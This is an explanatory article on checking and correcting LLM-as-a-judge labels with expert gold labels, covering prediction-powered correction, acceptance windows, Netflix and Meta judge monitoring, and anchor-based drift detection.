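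SynthAVE provides a small comparison of auditing with and without the judges' label, on a more objective task. The first auditor saw the judges' majority label, while the second saw neither that label nor the first auditor's decision. The first overturned 12 of 400 labels and the second only 5, so there is no sign that seeing the label made the first auditor more lenient. However, the published counts cannot all be right, because the two auditors reportedly disagreed on five items, and a difference of seven overturned labels requires at least seven disagreements.

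Hiding the label takes the company almost no effort. The company should also mix the disputed replies with the random sample, so that experts can't tell why each reply was chosen. An expert who knows that a batch contains only disputed cases will expect to find errors.

Experts can safely see a model's work when they are helping to write reference answers. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) showed 411 finance professionals sets of three model-written company briefings and asked which they preferred and how to improve it, in a survey designed to take less than five minutes per set. A model then revised the briefings, using either the written comments or the preference votes alone. In a blind survey, 100 other professionals judged both kinds of revision better than the briefings the first group had preferred. The study did not compare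 the revisions with briefings that experts had written from scratch, so critique may still produce weaker references than expert writing. But the company could use the same safeguard for its own model replies by having people who did not work on the drafts make the final judgement.

### When the experts are wrong

Blind experts still make mistakes, and a wrong gold label counts against a judge that is right. Suppose the judge is right on a share a of replies, the experts are right on a share h, and their mistakes are unrelated. With two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

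measured agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If the judge is right 93.5% of the time and the experts 95%, measured agreement is only about 89%. Even a perfect judge would agree with the experts only 95% of the time.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used models to search for labelling mistakes in four established test sets, whose labels record whether a text is consistent with its source. They sampled 160 items from each set and combined the answers of four models, each given four prompts. Two of the researchers then relabelled the items where the combined answer differed from the stored label. They worked separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed their disagreements.

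The stored label was wrong for 6.2% to 21.2% of the sampled items, depending on the set. With corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the team had trained for the task, fell from second place to eighth out of nine.

These results do not justify replacing human labels whenever models disagree with them. The published rates imply that the stored label was wrong in about 84 of 182 disagreements, or slightly less than half. That share rose to more than two thirds where the models' confidence exceeded 95%. The experts also found the relabelling difficult. They agreed on 75.7% of the items before discussion (kappa 0.49) and 93.2% afterwards (kappa 0.85).

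The procedure also favours the models it used. Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the disputed items, so every correction moved the reference towards the models' combined answer. Mistakes that the models shared with the stored labels remained. GPT-4 was one of the four models, so some of its gain may come from this bias. A random check of the undisputed items, like the one in SynthAVE, would have shown how many errors were left.

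Newer work supports the basic finding. The audits of DeepFact and MedCalc-Bench described earlier also relied on models to expose wrong labels.

The company can use the judge to check its experts without influencing them. Each expert labels a reply blind, and the system saves that label. If it differs from the judge's, a second expert sees both labels with their reasons, but not which one came from the judge. The company should also have a second expert review a random sample of replies where the labels agree, or its gold labels will gradually move towards the judge's answers.

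### Correcting the judge's average

So far the expert labels have measured the judge's errors and fixed some of them. They can also correct an average over the whole set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this, whose simplest case is an old technique from survey sampling. For any reply,

gold label = silver label + (gold label − silver label)

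The same holds for averages. The company knows the silver label of every reply, so it can calculate the first average directly. It has to estimate the second, the mean gap, from the random sample that its experts labelled:

corrected share = (silver mean over all N replies) + (mean of gold minus silver over the n expert-labelled replies)

Suppose the judge also marks whether each reply solves the customer's problem, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It marks 62% of the 5,000 replies as solving the problem. On a random 300 of them, the experts' share is 5 percentage points lower than the judge's share on the same replies. The corrected share is 62% − 5% = 57%.

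The standard error, which measures the typical random error in the estimate, combines the uncertainty of the two averages:

standard error = √(variance of (gold − silver) ÷ n + variance of silver ÷ N)

If the silver and gold labels differ on 10% of replies, the gap has a variance of 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The silver labels have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. The standard error of the corrected score is therefore √(0.0975 ÷ 300 + 0.2356 ÷ 5,000), or 1.9 percentage points. Using the 300 gold labels alone would give √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 300), or 2.9 points. With the correction, 300 expert labels are about as precise as 660 without it.

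The correction works because the gap between the model judge's label and the expert's varies less than the labels themselves. The gap is zero on 90% of the replies, so 300 expert-labelled replies are enough to estimate its mean quite well. The corrected figure is right on average even if the judge is inaccurate, but a less accurate judge makes it less precise.

#### What the correction assumes

The expert-labelled replies must be a random sample of the replies that the judge labelled. If half of them came from the disputed pile, the mean gap would be too large unless the company weighted them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most research on correcting judges assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier labels, although some newer methods allow plans that do.

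The judge must also not have learned from the expert labels used to correct it. If the company pastes some of the 300 labelled replies into the judge's prompt as examples, the judge will probably agree with the experts unusually often on those replies, and the estimated gap will be too small. Anchoring also makes the estimated gap too small. If the experts saw the judge's labels and let half of each kind of error pass, the estimated gap would be −2.5 points instead of −5, and the company would publish 59.5% instead of 57%.

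The company has to measure the gap between the judge's labels and the experts' labels again every quarter, because the gap depends on the share of each kind of reply as well as on the judge. If the experts' criteria change, the corrected figure will change too.

Correcting the average does not correct the individual labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a 2025 study of a more elaborate statistical correction, human labels for 10% of items cut the average error in an estimated share from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7 in one group of tests, and from 27.3 to 4.0 in another. According to the study, these figures overstate the benefit of a simple random sample, because the researchers used the human labels to group the tests. The human labels did not help the method tell which of the remaining items were positive. The company could therefore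 publish a reliable estimate of the share of unacceptable replies while still testing its filters against thousands of unchecked labels.

### How many expert labels the correction saves

The simple correction can do worse than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it with a tuned version that gives the silver labels a weight λ:

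tuned estimate = gold mean on the sample + λ × (silver mean on all replies − silver mean on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the gold labels. The best λ is the covariance of the gold and silver labels divided by (1 + n ÷ N) times the variance of the silver labels. If the judge's labels correlate only weakly with the experts', the best λ is close to zero and the judge's labels hardly affect the result.

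They also tested an older method, which reverses the formula for a judge's reported share given near the start:

x = (y − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples this is less precise than the simple correction when the error rates come from the same expert labels. For yes/no labels, the tuned version has the best possible precision. The table applies their variance formulas to the chatbot company, with 300 gold labels and 5,000 silver ones. The last two rows use the working judge's usual error rates.

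| What the company estimates | Raw agreement | Gold alone | Reversed formula | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that solve the problem (57%) | 90.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Unacceptable replies (10%) | 93.5% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Unacceptable replies (2%) | 94.7% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

*Standard errors in percentage points.*

Agreement rises with each row, but the judge becomes less useful. When only 2% of replies are unacceptable, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and the simple correction adds more noise than it removes. The figures in that row are rough because a sample of 300 would contain only about six unacceptable replies.

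#### The limit of a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a general limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the gold and silver labels. However many silver labels a team collects, no unbiased method that treats the labels in this general way can make its gold labels worth more than

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

times their number. In the three rows of the table, the limit is 2.7, 1.9 and 1.2. High agreement does not guarantee any saving. The broken judge that called every reply harmless agreed with the experts 90% of the time, but its labels never vary, so they contain no information about which replies are harmful.

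Dorner and colleagues then considered the case where the tested model is at least as good as its judge. If the judge's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's true score, ρ² cannot exceed one half, and the saving is at most a factor of two. A limit like this makes sense because a judge that approved every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time would agree with the gold labels 95% of the time.

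In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models tested date from 2024, but the proof does not depend on which models a team uses.

The limit rises when the judge is better than the model it tests. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of four. A judge can be better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped in the MMLU experiments, though it did not raise the saving above a factor of two for a model stronger than the judge. Sampling separately within groups of similar items might help somewhat, but the same formula applies inside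 each group.

The chatbot company's judge will become less useful as its chatbot improves. The judge mislabels 6.5% of replies. When 10% of the chatbot's replies are unacceptable, the judge makes fewer mistakes than the chatbot, and the factor-of-two limit does not apply. When only 2% are unacceptable, the judge makes more mistakes than the chatbot, and 300 expert labels combined with the tuned correction give an estimate only about as precise as 360 expert labels would give without the judge.

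## Setting acceptance windows for items and labels

At each refresh, the company has to decide which new replies to keep and whether the judge's labels are good enough to use. An acceptance window is a range, set in advance, that a measurement must fall within for a reply or the labels to be accepted. If the company chose the range after seeing the results, it could always pick one that allowed the new version to pass.

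"Acceptance window" has no settled definition. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for how similar a rewritten mathematics problem may be to its original. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses "acceptance band" for the scores of model judges at Netflix. An item window determines whether a single reply enters the set, and a label window determines whether a judge or a whole version is good enough. Item windows can remove copies and very easy items, but one that favours hard items also lets in items with wrong labels. A label window protects the set only if the company measures agreement against fixed expert labels.

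### How similar an item may be to its seed

A model that has memorised the seed can answer a rewrite that is too similar to it, while a rewrite that is too different may be a new question to which the old label no longer applies.

Singh and colleagues put GSM8K problems into new stories but kept the numbers and answers. They measured similarity by comparing word counts, and discarded any variant that scored above 0.85 against its seed or a variant already kept. They also gave each variant to three models not otherwise used in the study. If all three solved it, the variant was probably easy, so it had to fall within a narrower window around 0.5.

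| Similarity allowed for variants that all three models solved | Variants in the final set |
|---|---|
| No extra limit | 685 |
| 0.30–0.70 | 498 |
| 0.35–0.65 | 386 |
| 0.40–0.60 | 300 |
| 0.45–0.55 | 199 |
| All such variants removed | 111 |

The choice of window also affected the scores. Singh and colleagues applied the procedure to two sets of GSM8K problems that other researchers had already altered. With the 0.40–0.60 window, models scored on average 8.5% and 13.5% lower on the resulting sets than on the original problems. At the strictest setting, the average drop for such combined sets was about 28%. If the chatbot company tightened its window between two refreshes, every filter it tests could seem to get worse.

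Most published limits are rules of thumb. Singh and colleagues chose 0.85 because it is a common cut-off for near-duplicates in text search. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) recommends a closer look at pairs of exam questions that score from 0.65 to 0.79 and treats pairs below 0.30 as no concern, but it calls its bands heuristic.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) bases its similarity limit on paraphrases. GPT-4.1 wrote 50 paraphrases of each original statement, and the researchers measured the embedding similarity of every pair. Because 95% of the pairs scored above 0.8124, they kept a new text only if it scored below that against the texts they already had. The remaining 5% is a share of the paraphrases, while the share among the kept texts depends on how many paraphrases the model produced, so their conclusion that at most 5% of the kept texts are paraphrases does not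 follow. If 800 of 1,000 new texts were paraphrases and 5% of those passed, the 40 paraphrases would make up 17% of the kept texts, assuming the other 200 texts all passed.

The company can't simply copy one of these limits, because each way of computing similarity has its own scale. With some embeddings, answers that express different ideas still have a similarity of about 0.7, so a 0.40–0.60 window would reject most of them.

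#### Similar wording with the opposite meaning

Similarity windows give little protection against wrong labels. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a check that an AI agent system used to detect rewrites that had changed an instruction. The check raised an alarm if embedding similarity fell below 0.60, and it caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking changes Frias tried. One of these changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from people with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

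Changing a single word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful rephrasing can change nearly every word. A different threshold would not have helped, because the harmful changes scored between 0.83 and almost 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. A ceiling of 0.85 would have rejected the reversed drug instruction as a near-copy, but also all 15 faithful rewrites.

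Frias used small test sets from a single project. Some embedding models did better when reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, but switching to one of those models did not fix the check on new texts. The company should use similarity to remove copies and have a judge or an expert check whether the label still holds.

### How many models may answer correctly

Another kind of item window limits the share of models that get an item right, because an item that every model gets right doesn't help compare them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares several windows for the average pass rate across nine models, including 5% to 95%, and finds that narrow windows leave too few items.

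*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) describes a test on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling. Its makers started with 3,000 items and removed 508, including 477 that all six of their models had solved. They aimed for 96 or 104 items per category and kept every item in categories that fell short, so small categories did not lose items for being easy. But in larger categories, they gave the lowest priority for removal to items that no model had solved, which are the items most likely to have a wrong answer.

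Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, send such items to people. Their test asks models to match different images of the same building, such as photographs and floor plans. They generated 2,200 questions and gave them to four models. On 1,013 of the questions, at most two models were correct, and on 147 of these, none were. The researchers reviewed these 1,013 by hand and kept 354 that two people had approved. They also balanced the set across question types, so not all of the discarded items were faulty.

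Comparing strong and weak models can also help identify wrong stored answers. For training tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) requires a strong model to succeed at least 12.5 percentage points more often than a weak one, unless the weak one never succeeds. When the weak model does better, the stored answer is often plausible but wrong. Land and Bikel used the same clue to find wrong references in older benchmarks.

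### Why hard items are often mislabelled

Suppose 5% of the company's labels are wrong, and a model gives the right label 95% of the time. With two possible labels, the model appears to fail an item if it is right and the stored label is wrong, or if it is wrong and the stored label is right. If both are wrong, they match. With e as the share of wrong labels and a as the model's true accuracy, and assuming unrelated mistakes,

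share of failures that are mislabelled = e × a ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

Both e × a and (1 − e) × (1 − a) are 0.0475, so half of the model's apparent failures are mislabelled. In a set of 5,000 replies, the model would fail 475, and about 238 of those would have a wrong label. Keeping only the replies the model failed would raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to 50%. Another model with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would score 50% on the resulting set.

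| Model's true accuracy | 2% of labels wrong | 5% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| 90% | 16% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 28% | 50% | 68% |
| 99% | 67% | 84% | 92% |

*Share of the model's apparent failures that are mislabelled.*

As a model improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its disagreements with the labels, because the model makes fewer real mistakes while the number of wrong labels stays the same. When the model and the labels are wrong equally often, this share is one half even if their mistakes are related, because excluding the items on which both are wrong leaves equal numbers of model mistakes and wrong labels. Otherwise, shared mistakes lower the share for models that are wrong more often than the labels and raise it for models that are wrong less often.

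Choosing items that several models fail can raise the share of mislabelled items even further. If three models are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, 99.7% of the items that all three fail would be mislabelled. The real figure would be lower, since models share many mistakes.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, measured this effect in a set of 380 multiple-choice questions written by bioengineering researchers. After testing 21 models, they selected the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. Experts from 17 research groups then reviewed the shuffled questions without knowing which were which. The reviewers wanted changes to 16 of the 20 hardest questions and only 5 of the 20 easiest. They often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible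 answer.

A question can need changes even if its answer is right, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table. The rules for combining votes also favoured revision when the experts were split. A random sample would still have given a very different picture of the set than a sample of hard items. Five of the 20 easiest questions were faulty, so unanimous success doesn't guarantee that a question is sound.

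The company can still look for hard replies, but if few models label a reply correctly, an expert should label it without seeing the stored label before it enters the set.

### Netflix's rule for its judges

Label windows usually set a minimum for how well a judge must agree with people. Kong and colleagues describe judges that check short messages explaining why Netflix recommends a title. A message might say, for example, that a holiday romance resembles one the viewer has watched. The system produced hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, and the judges' results determined which ones viewers could see.

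Each week, the team draws about 300 explanations. The sample includes ones that passed at once, ones that passed after revision and ones that the system dropped, and it favours new titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority label counts as correct. The team then scores the judge, and each rater individually, against the majority label on three measures:

- the share of bad explanations rejected
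- the share of good explanations passed
- the share of bad explanations rejected for the right reason

On each measure, the judge must satisfy

judge's score ≥ mean of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The team applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles, where it expects problems to appear first. A score below the floor on any measure triggers an alert.

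During a five-week trial with tens of millions of viewers, the judge stayed above the floor on every measure in every weekly sample, including for new titles. It therefore never triggered retuning on the live service, and the team has tested retuning only offline. Kong and colleagues do not report the weekly scores or floors, so readers can't tell how close the judge came to an alert.

#### What a wider band lets through

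Suppose three raters score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.88 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so the floor is 0.80. If they score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 instead, the mean is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.15 and the floor drops to 0.50. (These figures use the usual sample formula. Dividing by the number of raters, instead of one less, gives floors of 0.81 and 0.56.)

The band is designed to widen when human raters disagree more. Kong and colleagues argue that people disagree more on harder samples, and that the judge should not be penalised for difficulty that people also experience. This is reasonable when hard cases cause the disagreement. But raters also disagree when the guidelines are vague or one of them is careless, and the floor drops in those weeks too. A judge that tossed a coin would reject half of the bad explanations and pass half of the good ones, so it would meet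 a floor of 0.50 on both measures.

| Raters' scores | Floor | Judge scoring 0.85 | Judge scoring 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96 | alert | alert |
| 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 | 0.80 | accepted | alert |
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.50 | accepted | accepted |
| 0.92, 0.88, 0.60 | 0.45 | accepted | accepted |

The last row differs from the second only because one rater did badly, which lowers the floor from 0.80 to 0.45. A fixed floor of 0.80 would accept the better judge and reject the weaker one in all four weeks. But if the items were so hard that careful raters reached only 0.75, a fixed floor would reject a judge as good as the raters.

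With only three raters, the standard deviation is also very uncertain. Suppose raters' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06. Even if the three raters' mean is exactly 0.88, the floor can fall anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.86 by chance.

The rule is stricter than it looks because each rater's vote helps decide the majority label, while the judge's does not. If three raters and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a rater matches the majority 91% of the time and the judge only 88%.

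The chatbot company could combine the two kinds of floor by requiring the judge to reach 0.80 and to stay within the experts' band. A hard quarter might then cause a false alert, but the only consequence would be an investigation. The company should also investigate when its experts disagree unusually often, since the policy may need clearer wording.

### Why the reference must stay fixed

Suppose the company accepts a new version if its agreement with the experts is no more than two points below the previous version's. Starting from 93.5%, agreement could fall to 91.5% at the first refresh, 89.5% at the second and 81.5% at the sixth. Every version would pass despite a total fall of 12 points. If the company instead measured the two points from the first version, the floor would stay at 91.5% and the second refresh would raise an alert.

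Regulators of medical software face the same problem, which *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls bio-creep. In one simulation, a developer submits a series of models that gradually deteriorate, although each is acceptable compared with the one before. Quality consistently declined under a policy that checked each model only against the most recently approved one, while policies that checked it against all previously approved models kept the decline under control.

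The meaning of each label also has to stay fixed. Netflix's rule compares the judge with the current week's raters, so if both became more lenient together, the judge's score might not change. This could happen after a change to the guidelines, which raters and judges both use. Kong and colleagues see an advantage in updating both at once. This keeps them consistent, but agreement between raters and judges isn't enough to establish whether "bad" still means what it meant last month.

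The company therefore needs to keep some gold labels the same at each refresh. *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, proposes an anchor set of held-out items with frozen human labels. If the company changes its policy, its experts should relabel those items and start a new series of agreement figures, so that nobody mistakes the policy change for a change in the judge.

The window also has to suit the sample size. With 300 random expert labels per quarter, an unchanged judge would appear to fall by more than two points in about one quarter out of six.

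### Minimums for each label and category

An overall floor can hide a judge's failure on one label. The broken judge that calls every reply harmless would meet a floor of 90%. Netflix avoids this by scoring good and bad explanations separately. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe judges at Meta that assess customer-service chatbots, and combine the two error rates in one figure:

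net detection rate = TPR − FPR

This is 0 for the broken judge and 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 for the working judge. It is also the fraction of any real change that appears in the judge's figures, so if the true share of unacceptable replies rises by four points, the working judge's figure will rise by three.

Each topic needs a minimum as well. If the judge's accuracy on the 100 drug-interaction replies fell from 90% to 40%, overall agreement would drop by only one point. Suppose experts label ten of those replies and the company requires the judge to get at least eight right. A judge with 40% accuracy would pass about 1% of the time, while one with 90% accuracy would fail 7% of the time.

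That test is useful for one topic, but applying it to 20 topics would raise at least one false alert in about three out of four refreshes. The company could set such minimums only for the few topics where mistakes are dangerous, and have experts label more than ten replies on each.

### Agreement over several months

Netflix's five weeks are too short to show how long a judge stays reliable. Luo and Gao followed theirs for longer and found that agreement could improve. Their judge had been in use for more than a year before they first compared it with independently audited labels from live conversations. On one task, finding conversations where the chatbot failed even though it had the necessary information, the judge's net detection rate was −0.02, no better than guessing. Tests of the system's separate components had looked acceptable, and human reviewers working alongside the judge had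 made up for its weakness.

The team then tracked one chatbot in one region for four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate rose by 0.55 on that task and by 0.17 to 0.28 on three others, while the human reviewers' rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Over the next ten weeks, both levelled off, except that the judge's rate for detecting missing business information fell by 0.07, about two fifths of its earlier gain.

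During the months of improvement, the team revised guidelines, released new judges and trained reviewers, so the results do not show which change helped or what would happen to a judge that nobody maintained. The Meta and Netflix measurements also come from live systems, and agreement on a refreshed test set could change differently.

After those ten weeks, the human reviewers' labels always matched the audited labels. Luo and Gao treat this as a breakdown in the measurement rather than as perfect reviewing. Under Netflix's rule, perfect rater scores would set the floor at 1.00, so a single mistake by the judge would raise an alert.

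A label window should therefore have an upper limit too. If the judge suddenly agrees with the experts more often than two experts working separately agree with each other, the company should check whether the experts have seen the judge's labels and whether expert-labelled replies have ended up in the judge's prompt.

### When a figure falls outside the window

If a new reply falls outside its window, the company can discard it, generate another or ask an expert. When a judge decides which replies pass, each retry gives it another chance to pass an unacceptable one. Netflix allows up to three retries for an explanation that its judges reject, and uses the judge's reason to guide the next attempt. If the chatbot company did the same with its working judge, which misses 20% of unacceptable replies, and all four attempts were unacceptable, there would be a 59% chance of one passing (assuming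 independent mistakes). Experts should therefore check a separate sample of replies that passed only after a retry.

If the judge falls below its floor, Netflix plans to retune the judge's instructions on the enlarged set of human labels. A person then has to approve the new instructions, and the team keeps the old ones in case it needs to restore them. Luo and Gao also investigate the human reviewers, since either side could be at fault. After such investigations, the labelling caught 80% of failed conversations on one product, up from 58%. On another, it caught 81% of the cases of missing business information, up from 24%. There were no control groups, and figures that have just hit a low often recover somewhat on their own.

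*PromptOps* (2026) warns that changing a judge's prompt can fix known failures but cause new mistakes on cases the judge used to handle well. The company should therefore test the retuned judge on its fixed gold labels as well as on the replies that caused the alert. Luo and Gao keep a separate, unchanging set of expert-checked examples for this purpose.

In the meantime, the company can keep testing its filters on the last accepted version. It can still publish the share of unacceptable replies, corrected with its random sample of expert labels.

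## Finding what changed: the judge, the items or the experts' standard

Suppose the company's floor for agreement is 88%. Last quarter the judge matched the experts on 91% of a random sample. This quarter, with a new judge and a new batch of replies, it matches them on only 80%. To find the cause, the company can change one thing at a time:

1. The new judge labels last quarter's replies, which already have expert labels.
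2. The old judge labels this quarter's replies.
3. Experts relabel some of last quarter's replies without seeing the earlier labels.

Running the judges costs a few dollars, so it makes sense to do that before using expert time. The company should also rule out a software fault. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that, in one of their experiments, the program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. It had not saved the raw text, so they could not tell how many changed verdicts were genuine. Another quick check is to rerun the old judge on last quarter's replies. If the new labels differ from the stored ones, either the judge's answers vary from run to run or the provider has altered the model.

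### The two-by-two comparison

| | Old items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 91% | 90% |
| New judge | 86% | 80% |

On the old items, changing the judge costs 91 − 86 = 5 points. With the old judge, changing the items costs 91 − 90 = 1 point. Those two losses would leave agreement at 85%, but it is 80%, so another 5 points come from the combination of the new judge and the new items:

combination = (91 − 80) − 5 − 1 = 5

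The new judge is 5 points worse than the old one on last quarter's replies and 10 points worse on this quarter's. This could happen if more customers asked about medication this quarter and the new judge misreads that part of the policy. Testing only on last quarter's replies would have missed half of the 10-point loss.

It helps to report the extra effect of combining the two changes as a separate figure, because otherwise the points attributed to each change depend on which comes first. If the company changed the judge first, it would attribute 5 points to the judge and 6 to the items. If it changed the items first, it would attribute 1 point to the items and 10 to the judge.

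With 300 expert labels per quarter, some of these effects are uncertain. Suppose that only the old judge is right on 8% of the old replies and only the new judge is right on 3%, and that these figures are 14% and 4% for the new replies. The 95% margins of error are then about 3.7 points for the judge effect, 4.7 for the item effect and 6.0 for the combination. The company can be fairly sure that the new judge is worse, but its extra loss of accuracy on new items could be due to chance. Reading the 42 new replies that only the old judge labelled correctly would help. If most of them are about medication, the combination effect is probably real.

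The comparison requires access to the old judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, lost access to one model version partway through when the provider restricted it. Without the 90% figure, the company could still attribute 5 points to the judge, but it could not divide the other 6 between the items and the combination. The company should therefore have the old judge label a sample of new replies before the provider withdraws the model.

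The table also cannot separate a change in the items from a change in the experts, since last quarter's experts labelled the old items and this quarter's experts labelled the new ones. Having this quarter's experts relabel old items isolates the change in the experts. Suppose they relabel 300 old replies and change 24 labels, 21 from acceptable to unacceptable and three the other way. Ordinary inconsistency should produce about as many changes in each direction. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000, so the experts have become stricter.

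If the old judge matches only 87% of the fresh labels on those old replies, the stricter standard lowers agreement by 4 points. The new replies, at 90%, are then 3 points easier than the old ones, and the 1-point item effect in the table is the net effect of these two opposing changes.

### Watching for a silent change of judge

All of this assumes that the company knows when its judge changed, but a provider can update a hosted model without notice. *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, proposes a way to detect this with an anchor set:

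1. Before monitoring starts, experts label the anchors. Nobody changes those labels afterwards.
2. At regular intervals, such as after every five live replies, the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random.
3. The monitor calculates the gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales it: g = (judge's score − experts' score + 1) ÷ 2. The baseline q is the average g for the original judge over all the anchors.
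4. The monitor places an imaginary bet against "no change". It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake after each anchor by 1 + λ(q − g) to detect a harsher judge. A second stake, multiplied by 1 + λ(g − q), detects a more lenient one. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors.
5. The monitor raises an alarm when any stake reaches 2R ÷ α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For one criterion at 5%, the threshold is 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40.

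For the chatbot company, let "acceptable" be 1 and "unacceptable" 0. Then g is 0.5 when the judge matches the experts, 0 when it wrongly rejects a reply and 1 when it wrongly accepts one. The working judge wrongly rejects 4.5% of all replies and wrongly accepts 2%, so q is 0.935 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.4875. With λ at 1, the stake against a harsher judge changes as follows:

| Judge's label on the anchor | Stake multiplied by | How often, if nothing has changed |
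|---|---|---|
| Matches the experts | 0.9875 | 93.5% |
| Wrongly rejects | 1.4875 | 4.5% |
| Wrongly accepts | 0.4875 | 2.0% |

While the judge stays the same, the multiplier averages exactly 1. If the judge starts to reject 15% of acceptable replies instead of 5%, the stake typically grows by 2.9% per anchor and reaches 40 after about 130 anchors.

#### Why frequent checks do no harm

If 1,000 gamblers each start with £1, play a fair game and stop if they reach £40, their combined money stays at £1,000 on average. No more than 25 of them can be expected to reach £40, because 26 people with £40 would hold £1,040. A gambler's chance of ever reaching £40 is therefore at most one in 40, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks the balance. This result is called Ville's inequality, after a 1939 book by Jean Ville. Each of the company's two stakes has at most a 2.5% chance of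 ever causing a false alarm, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

An ordinary significance test does not control the overall chance of a false alarm when someone repeats it. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A team that tests its chart every week and investigates the first significant fall is therefore likely to end up investigating random variation.

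#### Blaming the judge or the chatbot

A separate monitor tests whether scores on live replies have fallen. A worse chatbot can lower those scores but has no effect on the anchors. The rule therefore attributes the change to the chatbot if only the live monitor triggers an alarm, and to the judge if the anchors trigger one.

A harsher judge lowers the live scores too, and the live monitor may raise an alarm first. So the rule waits for a set number of replies, called the guard window, before attributing the drop to the chatbot. If the anchors trigger an alarm within that window, the rule attributes the drop to the judge.

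#### How well it worked

Li tested the method on two sets of human-rated text, one of chatbot replies (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the 300th. The allowed false-alarm rate was 10%.

| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent version change caught, 200 anchors, one scored every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
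| Same change, 50 anchors, one scored every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt correctly blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, betting method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and raised most average scores by less than 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. On HelpSteer2, the typical alarm came about 500 items after the change. No run attributed the change to the chatbot. However, this was an easy test of the attribution rule, because the live monitor checks only for falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

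The stricter prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the live scores. The rule gave the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. In half of these runs the chatbot had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as the right verdict there too. The verdict therefore means that the company should stop relying on the live scores until it has dealt with the judge, but the chatbot may have got worse as well.

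The z-test compared recent anchors with the baseline after each new anchor. In 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs with a real change, it raised an alarm before the change happened.

#### What anchors can miss

The method tracks the average gap, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. After the version change, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by 0.008, although the two judges gave different scores to 30% of the items. The company could run another bet on the share of anchors where the judge's label matches the experts'.

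Anchors also reveal little about kinds of reply they don't include. In the two-by-two example, anchors drawn from the old items would show a loss of 5 points, but the new judge is 10 points worse on the new items. Even when the anchors cover a topic, there can be too few of them to detect a change in it. If 2% of 200 anchors are about drug interactions, only four would show a change limited to that topic.

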